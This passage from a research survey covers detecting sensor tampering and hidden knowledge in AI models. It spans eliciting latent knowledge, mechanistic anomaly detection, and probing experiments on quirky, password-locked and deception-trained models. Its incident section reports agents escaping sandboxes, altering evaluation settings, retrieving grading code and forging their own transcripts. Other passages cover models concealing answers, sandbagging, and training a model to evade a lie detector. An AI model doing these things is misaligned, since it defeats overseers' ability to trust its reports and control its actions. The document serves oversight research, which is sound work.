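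Sensors with a shared cause agree more often than independent sensors would, as do two cameras whose forecasts depend on one internal variable. In Xu's example, each sensor reports a diamond in 50% of the trusted cases, and both report it in 50%, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. A good explanation of the trusted set has to account for this agreement.

The method then works as follows:

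1. Explain why the two sensors report a diamond together so often in the trusted set.
2. Consider every partial explanation that still accounts for nearly all of this agreement, such as 99.9%.
3. For a new case, keep only the partial explanations that also account for the camera's reading and the plate's reading separately.
4. Of these, take the one that accounts for the least of the agreement between the two readings. If it leaves the agreement unexplained, raise an alarm.

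Suppose the AI builds a wall that stops a robber, which never happened in the trusted set. Step 3 forces the explanation to include the wall, because without it the robber would take the diamond and neither sensor reading would make sense. With the wall included, the explanation implies that the diamond is safe. Step 2 already forces it to include the link from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors, so it explains the agreement and no alarm goes off.

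If the AI instead rigs both the camera and the plate, step 3 forces the explanation to include each act of rigging, but nothing forces it to include the fact that the two false readings occur together. That agreement can go unexplained, so the detector raises an alarm.

An explanation can account for why each sensor reports a diamond without accounting for why both do, though Xu admits that this sounds absurd. This is possible because the explanations ARC has in mind treat the average of each reading and the covariance between the two readings as separate quantities, so leaving out a link can remove the covariance without changing the averages.

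Suppose two sensors each wrongly report a diamond in one in 1,000 of the cases where there is none, and their errors are independent. Both will then be wrong in one in a million of those cases. If we assume this never happens, we can still explain 99.9999% of the cases in which both sensors report a diamond. But the assumption is false when someone has rigged both sensors to report a diamond that isn't there.

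Xu also gives an example with five levers, each of which costs $1 to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops a robber. The fourth makes the first sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the second sensor. In training, all the levers were off and no robber came. A search for the cheapest way to get two good readings finds the plan of pulling levers 4 and 5, for $2. Ordinary anomaly detection would flag both this plan and the wall, because no one had pulled any lever before. The common-cause method should reject the $2 plan and accept the $3 wall.

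Filan objects that the two false readings do have a common cause: the AI's goal of making it look as if the diamond is there. Xu replies that this goal is not a detailed enough explanation, because the AI had to do something different to each sensor and the explanation has to cover both actions. Xu finds this part of the argument confusing, and thinks the argument is simpler for a model that only predicts than for one that also chooses actions.

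The causes may also meet at a variable other than the one people care about. If the predictor represents only "an object on the plate with this weight and appearance", a good counterfeit affects both sensors through the same variable as the real diamond, so the method would accept the counterfeit. A third sensor that responds to another property, such as how the object conducts heat, could move the meeting point closer to the diamond itself.

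A helpful AI might also change the sensors for good reasons. Filan mentions an AI that keeps the people watching the cameras healthy or helps them talk to each other, which could change how often their judgments agree. Xu suggests making such changes gradually. To add a sixth camera, people would use the five old ones to collect a new trusted set that includes the sixth, then retrain the detector. This works as long as some of the sensors people understand stay the same at each step.

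ARC mostly paused work on the method in 2022 while it worked out what an explanation is. Christiano said at the time that he had more confidence in the choice of research problem than in this strategy.

### Removing part of a plan

ARC's more recent proposal, which Matolcsi described in 2025, relies on the fact that half-finished tampering tends to look odd. Suppose the predictor can forecast what two cameras will show after any part of a plan is carried out. An honest plan locks a door and bars a window, and both steps are needed to keep the robber out. A tampering plan lets the robber in and feeds each camera a false picture.

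| Actions kept | Honest plan: camera 1, camera 2 | Tampering plan: camera 1, camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Diamond, diamond | Diamond, diamond |
| Only the first | Empty, empty | Diamond, empty |
| Only the second | Empty, empty | Empty, diamond |
| Neither | Empty, empty | Empty, empty |

The detector would try removing different parts of a plan and raise an alarm if the cameras disagreed in any of the resulting forecasts. Removing part of the tampering plan can leave one camera showing a diamond and the other an empty pedestal, whereas the cameras still agree when part of the honest plan is removed, even if the diamond is lost. The test does not depend on whether the plan resembles earlier ones, so a new defence should pass.

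Matolcsi calls this idea clever and possibly useful in some cases, but raises four objections. The first is that nobody has a general way to remove part of a plan. People could easily delete sentences from a plan in English, but the plans that matter most may be in a form that only the AI can read. People could still delete pieces of such a plan blindly, or add noise to the model's activations, and see whether the forecasts become inconsistent. Matolcsi considers such experiments very promising but does not see what ARC's theory of explanations adds to them.

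The number of possible removals is another problem. A plan with 40 actions has about 1.1 trillion subsets, too many to check in practice. Matolcsi is not very worried about this, because an efficient search can probably find the revealing ones. In the example above, removing one action at a time is enough, which takes only 40 runs for a 40-action plan. However, a plan with backups for each false picture would pass that simpler check.

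The third objection is that the AI could delegate the tampering by hiring people or building another AI to do it. If the detector removes half of the actions needed to hire people, they probably never start, and both cameras show an empty pedestal. If it removes something unimportant, they fake both pictures. Either way the cameras agree, as they would for an honest plan. A counterfeit diamond, or one screen that blocks both cameras, would cause the same problem, because a single action would fool every camera.

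ARC hopes to handle cases where the AI delegates tampering to hired people by removing parts of the explanation for the forecast instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include separate statements that the hired people will tamper with the first camera and that they will tamper with the second. Removing either statement should make the forecast inconsistent, because the cameras would disagree. But Matolcsi points out that the explanation for an honest defence also includes facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he doesn't know whether removing those would make the cameras disagree too. The explanation might also consist only of the general statement that the hired people do what the AI wants, with no separate statements about each camera to remove.

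Finally, the detector may flag an honest plan when a robber, not the AI, would be the one tampering. Suppose an honest AI protects the diamond and both cameras from a robber who wants to steal the diamond and fake the pictures. If the detector removes the protection for the diamond and one camera, the robber takes the diamond and fakes that camera's picture, but the other camera shows an empty pedestal, so the detector flags the plan. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet.

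Removing one action at a time would avoid this false alarm if each action protects only one thing. Without the action that protects the diamond, both cameras correctly show an empty pedestal. Without the action that protects a camera, the robber can fake its picture, but the diamond is still there and the pictures agree. The false alarm would return if one action, such as locking a door, protected both the diamond and a camera.

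### How often a new defence would set off the alarm

Matolcsi illustrates the problem of novelty with nanobots, machines too small to see, which never appeared in the trusted set. A robber sends a swarm of them to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. It is still the same diamond, and the cameras show it accurately. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any natural boundary would group this case with the normal ones and exclude sensor tampering.

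Others at ARC agree with Matolcsi that a detector based only on a set of examples would probably flag the nanobots. Matolcsi suspects that it would also raise false alarms constantly, for instance whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. The others expect false alarms only for stranger events, provided that the AI is otherwise behaving well.

The difference matters a lot when tampering is rare, say one night in 100,000. If a new kind of drill appears one night in ten and sets off the alarm each time, there are about 10,000 false alarms for each case of tampering. If the alarm goes off only for something as strange as nanobots, and that appears one night in 10,000, there are about ten. People could investigate ten alarms carefully, but probably not 10,000.

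Nobody can settle this disagreement by experiment yet. Matolcsi doubts that the disagreement has a definite meaning, because ARC has no working algorithm whose false alarms anyone could count. Xu thinks a model that has learned to add uses the same procedure on larger numbers, which supports the optimists. But a drill that defeats the vault's usual lock may require a response the AI has never used.

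Christiano gives two reasons why a detector that flags too much could still be useful. First, an AI restricted to familiar ways of keeping the diamond on camera might still find plans that no human could, depending on how its reasoning is organised. Second, for some dangers, people may be able to treat every unfamiliar case as suspicious and examine it more closely. One such danger may be an AI that behaves well only until it can get away with misbehaving.

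### When good and bad behaviour have the same motive

MAD might also fail to flag an attack by such an AI because, as Matolcsi objects, the same long-term aims could explain both the attack and the AI's earlier cooperation in training. A definition of the usual reason broad enough to include new defences might also include "it does whatever gains it power".

Vikrant Varma raised a similar problem in the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's post. Deceptive reasoning might lead a model to behave well in training, perhaps because the model had read about the detector. That reasoning would then be part of the correct explanation for the model's good behaviour, so the detector would find nothing new when the same reasoning led the model to lie.

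Christiano's reply, like his paperclip example, depends on what varies. In training the model always decides to tell the truth, so a partial explanation can treat that decision as a constant and still account for all of the model's behaviour there. If the model later decides to lie, this explanation fails and the detector raises an alarm.

For example, let b be 1 if the model believes the diamond is safe and 0 if it believes the diamond is gone. Let d be 1 if it decides to tell the truth and 0 if it decides to say "safe" whatever it believes. Its report is

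r = d · b + (1 − d).

In training, the model always decides to be honest (d = 1), so the simpler rule that its report matches its belief (r = b) explains every report. Later the model believes the diamond is gone (b = 0) and decides to lie (d = 0), so it reports that the diamond is there (r = 1). The simpler rule predicts r = 0, so the detector flags the report. This can happen even if the model's motive is the same as before, because the motive alone does not determine r.

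This version of the test can also accept new defences. If nanobots save the diamond and the model truthfully reports it, then b = 1 and r = 1, as the rule requires. But this works only if the detector takes b as given and doesn't examine why the model believes the diamond is safe, because the nanobots would be a new reason for that belief. Developers would therefore have to find where in a real network the model's beliefs end and its decision about what to report begins.

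The reply also depends on a clean trusted set. Matolcsi notes that a deceptive model may already have done small, invisible harm during training. Suppose it lied in 1% of the trusted cases, and the detector requires explanations to cover 99.9% of what happened. An explanation that always sets d to 1 no longer qualifies, so the detector has to include the decision to lie and may then accept later lies as normal.

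A detector that flags changes in anything that was constant during training can also flag harmless changes. Xu gives the example of a model trained only on data from before 2024. When the year changes to 2024, the detector may raise an alarm although nothing is wrong. Relaxing the rule would let some attacks through, because the same rule catches an AI that waits until day 50 to attack.

Ramana Kumar, another reader, worried that even a model without a hidden motive could use the same process for a safe diamond and a stolen one. Its circuits might happen to behave like object permanence in training without representing objects. A robber could then take the diamond while those circuits kept producing the usual forecast. Christiano replied that the detector needs only one partial explanation that covers the training cases but not the new one. He suspected that Kumar's scenario was impossible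 and asked for a concrete example. The closest example Christiano has found himself is the Fermat test, which passes the composite number 561 by the same calculation as a prime.

Kumar also argued that the proposal could not be proved wrong. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies, which is impossible if "knowing" simply means that a different explanation applies. Christiano answered that people can look for a model that intuitively seems to know the difference between two cases that no explanation separates. They can also avoid the word "know" by looking for a trained model that carries out a complex tampering plan without any such difference in explanation. If someone builds a detector, they can test it on backdoors and actual tampering.

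### Flagging everything new, or learning to accept some of it

Erik Jenner, whose experimental version of mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) needs no theory of explanation, distinguishes two tasks. In the first, the detector may flag anything outside the trusted set. In the second, it has to accept some cases outside that set, so it must learn from easy cases that people can check and apply what it learns to harder ones that they can't.

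Xu describes how the first task might work in practice. People list every mechanism that operated in the trusted set, and the detector flags any other. They investigate each alarm and, if the case is harmless, add its mechanism to the list. Each new harmless mechanism then causes one false alarm instead of one every time it operates, so a new kind of drill might require one investigation instead of thousands.

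This works only if new mechanisms appear slowly and people can recognise tampering once they look for it. A single wrong approval allows that kind of tampering from then on. Reviewers are also strongly tempted to approve, because with 1,050 false alarms for each true one, someone who approves every case without looking is right 99.9% of the time. Investigating after an alarm may be too late if an attack does its damage at once or if shutting the system down would itself be a disaster.

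The second task is necessary if people cannot tell whether the diamond is safe even after careful study. Jenner thinks MAD then needs an additional ingredient, which could come from interpretability if researchers learned to read what the model believes about the diamond. Christiano's common-cause method is an alternative, and exclusion fine-tuning, which trains a probe, applies a similar idea in practice. These methods rely on training to pick the intended rule from several that fit the easy cases equally well.

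Jenner is far from confident that they will work, but considers them more promising than hoping ordinary training will produce a direct translator. Xu told Filan in 2023 that the most likely outcome was that none of ARC's approach to MAD would work. But Xu expected that if the approach could handle familiar conditions, it would probably handle new ones too, because there seemed to be many ways to extend it.

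## Experiments on reading tampering from a model's internal state

The arguments about reporters and explanations mostly concern hypothetical models, so only experiments can show whether the models people train represent hidden facts in a form that a simple tool can read.

### A benchmark of faked measurements

An early test came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four collections of texts and paired each text with several yes-or-no measurements of whether a desired outcome occurred. Each collection has a trusted set, where every measurement matches the truth, and an untrusted set, which includes both real and fake positives. All the measurements are positive in both cases, but the outcome occurred only in the real positives.

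A detector has to rank real positives above fake ones without ground-truth labels for any untrusted case. The measurements don't help because they are the same for both.

The first collection consists of short Python programs that represent the vault as a list, which starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber each take a few actions, then the program prints the highest shine and hardness of any item in the vault, along with a description of the contents. In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents, then the robber takes the diamond. The program contains everything needed to work out that the diamond is gone, so it is an example of case (iii). The trusted programs use only 29 simple kinds of action, which never produce good measurements after a theft, and the untrusted programs add 76 harder kinds.

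The other collections cover different subjects:

- **Stories.** An AI has to reach a profit target, and the language model GPT-4 predicts what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records. Some of the AIs plan to deceive the auditor. Others really earn the money, but by hacking or forgery, so suspicious words are a poor guide.
- **Rewritten texts.** A language model revises a text according to a list of conditional instructions. The detector has to determine whether one particular condition was true, although other instructions can cause similar changes.
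- **Program correctness.** The measurements are test results. A function that should add two numbers but only doubles the first one passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

For each collection, Roger and colleagues trained a model to predict the measurements, including the false ones. They then tried two simple baselines. The first trains a model on the trusted cases alone. The second uses the measurement predictor's confidence, which may be lower when the good readings depend on tampering.

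Four other techniques leave the predictor unchanged and train a probe on its activations:

- The simplest trains the probe on trusted cases to predict whether all the measurements are good.
- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains it to separate trusted cases from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. Disagreement is a sign of partial tampering, and complete tampering may look similar inside the model.
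- *Dirtiness probing* trains it to separate trusted cases with good measurements from untrusted ones with good measurements, in the hope that the fakes look stranger.
- *Probing after concept erasure* first removes from the activations the direction that distinguishes good measurements from bad ones in the untrusted set. Real and fake positives both have good measurements, so this direction is not the one that separates them. The researchers then train the probe on trusted cases.

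The last technique, exclusion fine-tuning, changes the predictor as well. Suppose the predictor computes d, which is 1 if the diamond is in the vault, and t₁, t₂ and t₃, which are 1 if someone has rigged the corresponding measurement. All three measurements are then good if

d = 1, or t₁ = t₂ = t₃ = 1.

The technique trains the model to predict each separate measurement on all the data, but to predict "all three are good" only on trusted cases and on untrusted cases with at least one bad measurement. On these, the shorter rule "all three are good if d = 1" is always right. The excluded cases include the fake positives, which would teach the model to add the second half of the longer rule. (This follows the paper's formula. The accompanying text instead describes excluding the untrusted cases with a bad measurement, which would leave the fake positives in.) The longer rule also fits every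 remaining case, so the technique depends on training favoring the shorter one, much as ELK proposals depend on training favoring the direct translator.

| Collection | Size of model (parameters) | AUROC for predicting single measurements | Detection of fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | 350 million | 0.97 | Four techniques beat the baselines |
| Stories | 1.4 billion | 0.92 | Three probes beat the baselines, exclusion fine-tuning does badly |
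| Rewritten texts | 7 billion | 0.84 | Two probes beat the baselines |
| Program correctness | 2 billion | 0.77 | Nothing beats the baselines |

The ceiling for each collection is the performance of a probe trained with the true labels, which shows how much of the truth a simple probe could recover. For the stories, this ceiling is nearly perfect, and no technique comes close to it. For the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues write in one place that no technique comes close to the ceiling and in another that four do. Exclusion fine-tuning worked only on the diamond programs, which they call their least realistic collection.

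Some probes trained on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, meaning they usually ranked fake positives above real ones. The ceiling shows that the activations contained the truth, but these probes learned to detect something else from the trusted cases.

Probing for evidence of tampering did best on the stories and the rewritten texts. It needs examples of tampering that half succeeds, and has to generalise from them to tampering that succeeds completely, so it may miss a method that fools every sensor with a single action. In the rewritten texts and the program tests, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence, and Roger and colleagues could not say whether the weak results there came from the techniques or the data.

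The diamond test was also easier than a real vault in one respect, because the researchers removed the cases where the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been good even without the diamond. These cases, which combine a safe diamond with a rigged sensor, made up half of the generated data. None of the tampering came from a model trying to avoid detection.

### Models that give Bob's answers

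A different test starts with models that can answer correctly but sometimes don't. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so when asked whether 12 + 23 = 45, the model should answer "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob. They trained a "quirky" model for each combination of eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and 12 sets of questions, making 96 in total.

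They trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same. The two can differ on prompts with Bob, so testing a probe on those prompts shows which one it tracks, much as misleading footage distinguishes the direct translator from the human simulator.

To score a probe, Mallen and colleagues measured how much it recovers of the gap between Bob's false answers and the truth:

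(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the true answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the two. It is a supervised probe that compares the activations when "true" follows the question with those when "false" does.

They also trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This is closer to the vault problem, where people can label only the simple cases. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79, which still recovered 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. It recovered 92% of the gap when judging whether a review is positive, but only 40% on science questions.

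Which layer a probe reads matters a lot. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth for both names, while some in the later layers switched to predicting the model's false output. Developers would not have Bob's true answers to choose a layer with, so Mallen and colleagues used a rule that needs only Alice's. It takes the earliest layer whose score above chance is at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best AUROC is 0.90, the rule takes the first layer that reaches 0.88.

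Methods without labels did worse. The method that looks for a feature with opposite values on a statement and its negation recovered 54% after training on Alice's easy questions. The main attraction of using no labels is that the method should also be able to benefit from unlabelled hard questions, but it recovered only 15% when trained on all the prompts, including Bob's.

Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector. For each question, they collected the outputs of the probes at all layers into one list and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the lists for Alice's easy questions. They used none of Bob's prompts to build the detector. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, and almost perfectly on most tasks where the model behaved differently for the two names. This is probably because the probe outputs agree across layers on Alice's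 prompts but not on Bob's. Later detectors for quirky models have been less consistent.

These results are encouraging evidence that a model can represent a truth it does not output, but the conditions were favourable. The same model has to answer correctly for Alice, so training rewards it for computing the correct answers. A model that predicts camera footage is rewarded for representing the diamond only if doing so improves its predictions of the footage. The name "Bob" is also visible in the prompt, so the change is hidden only from someone who looks at the answer alone.

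### When truth is not the most prominent feature

Probes may do better on ordinary test questions than they would in practice. Canavan and colleagues built their three difficulties to check this, using the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the language model Llama 3.1.

The first difficulty is that other features may be more prominent than truth inside the model. In one test, each method had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, but the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, probably because these features are less prominent.

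In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political side better than the facts. The worry for the vault is that the methods could similarly track whether a person would believe a statement instead of whether it is true, since human belief may well be as prominent a feature as truth.

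The second difficulty is that nearly all the available examples may be harmless. Here the task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, almost every method had an AUROC of 0.75 or less. The exception was a probe trained instead on labelled true and false statements that one number is larger than another. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Surprisingly, training on number comparisons can help detect malicious commands, but the drop on the smaller model makes it hard to know in advance when it will.

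A trusted set with no tampering is an unbalanced training set of this kind. Probing for evidence of tampering partly avoids the problem by adding cases where the measurements disagree, but a developer may have no such cases.

The third difficulty is that some questions have no answer the model could know. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political opinions and measured how much of the spread in each method's scores came from the maths. A method that is confident only about maths would score nearly 100%, and one that is equally confident about both would score about 50%. Every method scored below 60%, even though some distinguished right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of over 0.8.

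This matters in case (i), where the predictor has no information about whether the diamond is there. A probe should then return an intermediate score. If it returns a confident "safe" instead, people may mistake that score for evidence that the diamond is there.

Canavan and colleagues also tried to improve the methods by combining many probes and by training on both easy labelled questions and hard unlabelled ones. Only the combinations of probes gave more weight to factual correctness than to political side, and neither approach was reliable across the tests. They warn that developers might not notice such a failure, because they would use these methods where they have no true answers to check against.

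### Knowledge that a model withholds

A more recent method, described in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026), adapts the concealed information test from police work. In that test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The adapted method presents the details as options in multiple-choice questions and looks for the reaction in the model's activations.

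Let xⱼ be the model's activations at the end of option j. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, Dingeto computes

w = average of (x for the correct option − mean x of the other options).

For a new question, each option gets the score rⱼ = ⟨xⱼ, w⟩, which measures how far its activations point in the direction w. The model seems to recognise the option with the highest score as correct. To detect concealment without knowing the right answer, Dingeto subtracts the chosen option's score from the highest score. Suppose the four scores are 0.2, 1.5, 0.1 and 0.3. If the model chooses the second option, the difference is 0. If it chooses the third, the difference is 1.4, which suggests that it is withholding the second.

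Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to give wrong answers. The method recovered the concealed answer in 70% to 87% of cases, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models could not answer and 25% for guessing. It also recovered 93% of the concealed answers from a model that someone else had locked to answer properly only when the prompt contains a password.

When Dingeto used a technique called unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, the figure fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions that the model had never been able to answer. The method can therefore help to distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that no longer has it. (Light retraining can restore some unlearned knowledge, so a low score does not prove that the knowledge has gone for good.)

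A control experiment showed how easily a probe can seem to read a model's knowledge. In a task with two options, a probe scored 0.985 at finding the truth the model concealed. But if a model always lies, the truth is the option it does not choose, so the probe could have succeeded by reading the output and reversing it. When Dingeto trained the probe on honest answers and tested it on lies, its score fell to chance. The multiple-choice method's scores did not fall to chance in the same test.

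The harder task is to distinguish questions on which a model conceals the answer from questions it cannot answer, since both lead to wrong outputs. The table gives AUROCs for detectors that use the model's activations, its outputs, or both. The third model suppresses its answers through a technique called circuit breaking.

| Model | Activations | Outputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to underperform | 0.718 | 0.645 | — |
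| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

Activations add some information in each case, but less than one might expect. The password-locked and circuit-broken models give wrong answers with low confidence, so their outputs already reveal a lot. According to Dingeto, activations help most when a model conceals an answer confidently.

Detectors that read only outputs may also stop working as models grow. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) told models to conceal what they knew about a topic such as athletes or wars, then trained classifiers to recognise these models from short stories on unrelated subjects. The classifiers had some success with models of around 8 billion parameters, but did no better than guessing on Llama3-70B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, even when trained on outputs from the model being tested. This task is harder than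 Dingeto's because the auditor does not ask about the hidden topic, so the two results do not directly show how much better it is to read activations than outputs. Dingeto's main experiments used a model with 9 billion parameters, and it is not clear that concealed answers remain as easy to read in much larger models.

Dingeto also trained a model to evade the method. The model kept its abilities, but the method then recovered the model's concealed answers no better than it recovered answers to questions the model could not answer. In an earlier version of the experiment, a fixed probe seemed to withstand this attack, but Dingeto retracted that result because the probe had been tested on the same questions it was trained on. The attack may distort the activations in a way that another detector could pick up, but nobody has shown that such a detector would withstand further training to evade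 it.

The method is hard to apply to the vault because it needs examples where the right answer is known. It also needs a list of possible answers, but that is easy to provide for "is the diamond there?". More importantly, the experiments tested facts that models learned in training, such as answers to biology questions. They don't show whether a predictor represents an inference about a new event, such as a robbery, in the same way.

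### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in words, in order to find problems nobody has anticipated. In December 2025, Anthropic published activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations. It followed in April 2026 with introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning.

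Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model they want to study. The first receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, producing ĥ. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. A description earns a better reward the more it helps the second copy, so no person has to label what an activation means. The finished versions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

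This is very close to the ELK proposal to reward a reporter for helping a second AI, which let the reporter use its wording as a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In practice, the text stays readable because they first train both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalise the first copy for drifting too far from its starting point. The result suggests that training does not produce secret codes first, at least from this starting point, but it does not rule them out under stronger training.

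The descriptions have helped in real investigations. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had concluded the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training examples where the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. The method also found cases where Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Nobody can check such a belief directly, but as expected, the descriptions mentioned testing more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

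To check that the descriptions reflect something the model uses, the researchers looked at Claude as it planned a rhyme ending in "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then wrote the new rhyme about half the time.

The main weakness of the descriptions is that they include false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so the descriptions can suggest where an investigator should look. They are less helpful in the vault, where it may already be obvious that the scene involves a robbery and a camera, and people need to know whether the diamond is still there. That detail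 could also be part of the 20% to 40% of variation that the descriptions do not capture.

Demand for these tools is growing because models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

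### Agents that interfere with their own evaluation

AI agents have already altered the records and settings people use to judge them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. In the same month, Anthropic published case studies of misbehaviour by several developers' models, which included falsifying the labels used to monitor AI.

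In the vault analogy, changing an evaluation setting corresponds to tampering with a sensor, since it can improve a score without improving the work. But it was not hidden in the sense of case (i), because OpenAI could describe the actions afterwards, so the actions must have left a record somewhere.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That system was not running at the time. The statement is OpenAI's own judgment after the event, but if it is right, there were early warning signs in plain text that nobody was watching for.

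Some of the records were unreliable. Investigators from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful forgeries, all small, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

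That figure counts only the forgeries METR found, so there may have been more. Nobody could detect a perfect forgery from the transcript alone, but comparing the transcript with an independent record, such as a log on a computer the agent could not reach, might reveal the change, as in case (ii). The model's activations might also have shown that an agent was altering its own record.

According to Henry, neither OpenAI's report nor METR's describes any attempt to examine the activations. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either. Henry sees the incident as an argument for reading models' internals, but it is at most a reason to try, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over many steps in complex environments. Testing such techniques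 on the next incident would require developers to save the activations as the agents work, or to keep the model and an unaltered record of its inputs available afterwards.

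## Experiments on detecting unusual processing

Researchers have hardly any recorded cases of real tampering, so they test mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) on models they have trained to work in two different ways. They train the detector on examples of one way and test whether it flags examples of the other.

### Quirky models with unfamiliar names

Quirky models follow a faulty rule when the prompt names Bob instead of Alice. The first anomaly detector for these models did very well. But a detector could get a perfect score just by noticing which name was in the prompt, according to *MAD research update* from EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that made the models. Realistic triggers are likely to be much subtler.

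Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 32, half of them Alice-like and half Bob-like. They trained their detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with 24 new names, twelve Alice-like and twelve Bob-like. They ran the experiment on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For a standard detector on Mistral, the extra names made several tasks much harder and only one easier.

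A detector needs features to measure and a rule for scoring them. The simplest features are the model's activations. Attention heads are components that move information between words, and attribution features estimate how much the answer would change if someone replaced a head's output with its average value. "Probe shift" estimates how much such replacements would change the output of a probe that predicts the model's answers. Johnston and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero on any one input. They counted how many of these features were active on a test question but never on a trusted one.

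For most features, they compared the Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. If a new point is 4 units from the nearest trusted examples, and those are only 1 unit from each other, its local outlier factor is about 4. They also tried two methods that produce their own scores. One is a probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, and the other measures how much the model's answer shifts when the prompt suggests "no" and repeats the question.

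The table gives the average AUROC over all tasks for detectors that learned only from trusted examples.

| Features | Scoring rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
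| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of new features | — | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | Probe's own score | 0.642 | — |
| Repeated question | Shift in the answer | 0.506 | — |

Bob's rule sometimes gives the correct answer, and the output then does not reveal which rule the model is using. The detectors did about as well on these questions as on the others. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.83 when Bob's rule gave the correct answer and 0.79 when it did not. MAD depends on being able to detect unusual processing when the output looks normal. However, the detectors may have picked up the type of name and not the faulty rule itself, because a quirky model has to work out which group a name belongs to before it can choose a rule.

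### Where the detectors failed

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table shows the average and the best AUROC among the detectors that learned only from trusted examples.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Is a city's population above a given number? | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
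| Is a review positive? | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | — | — |

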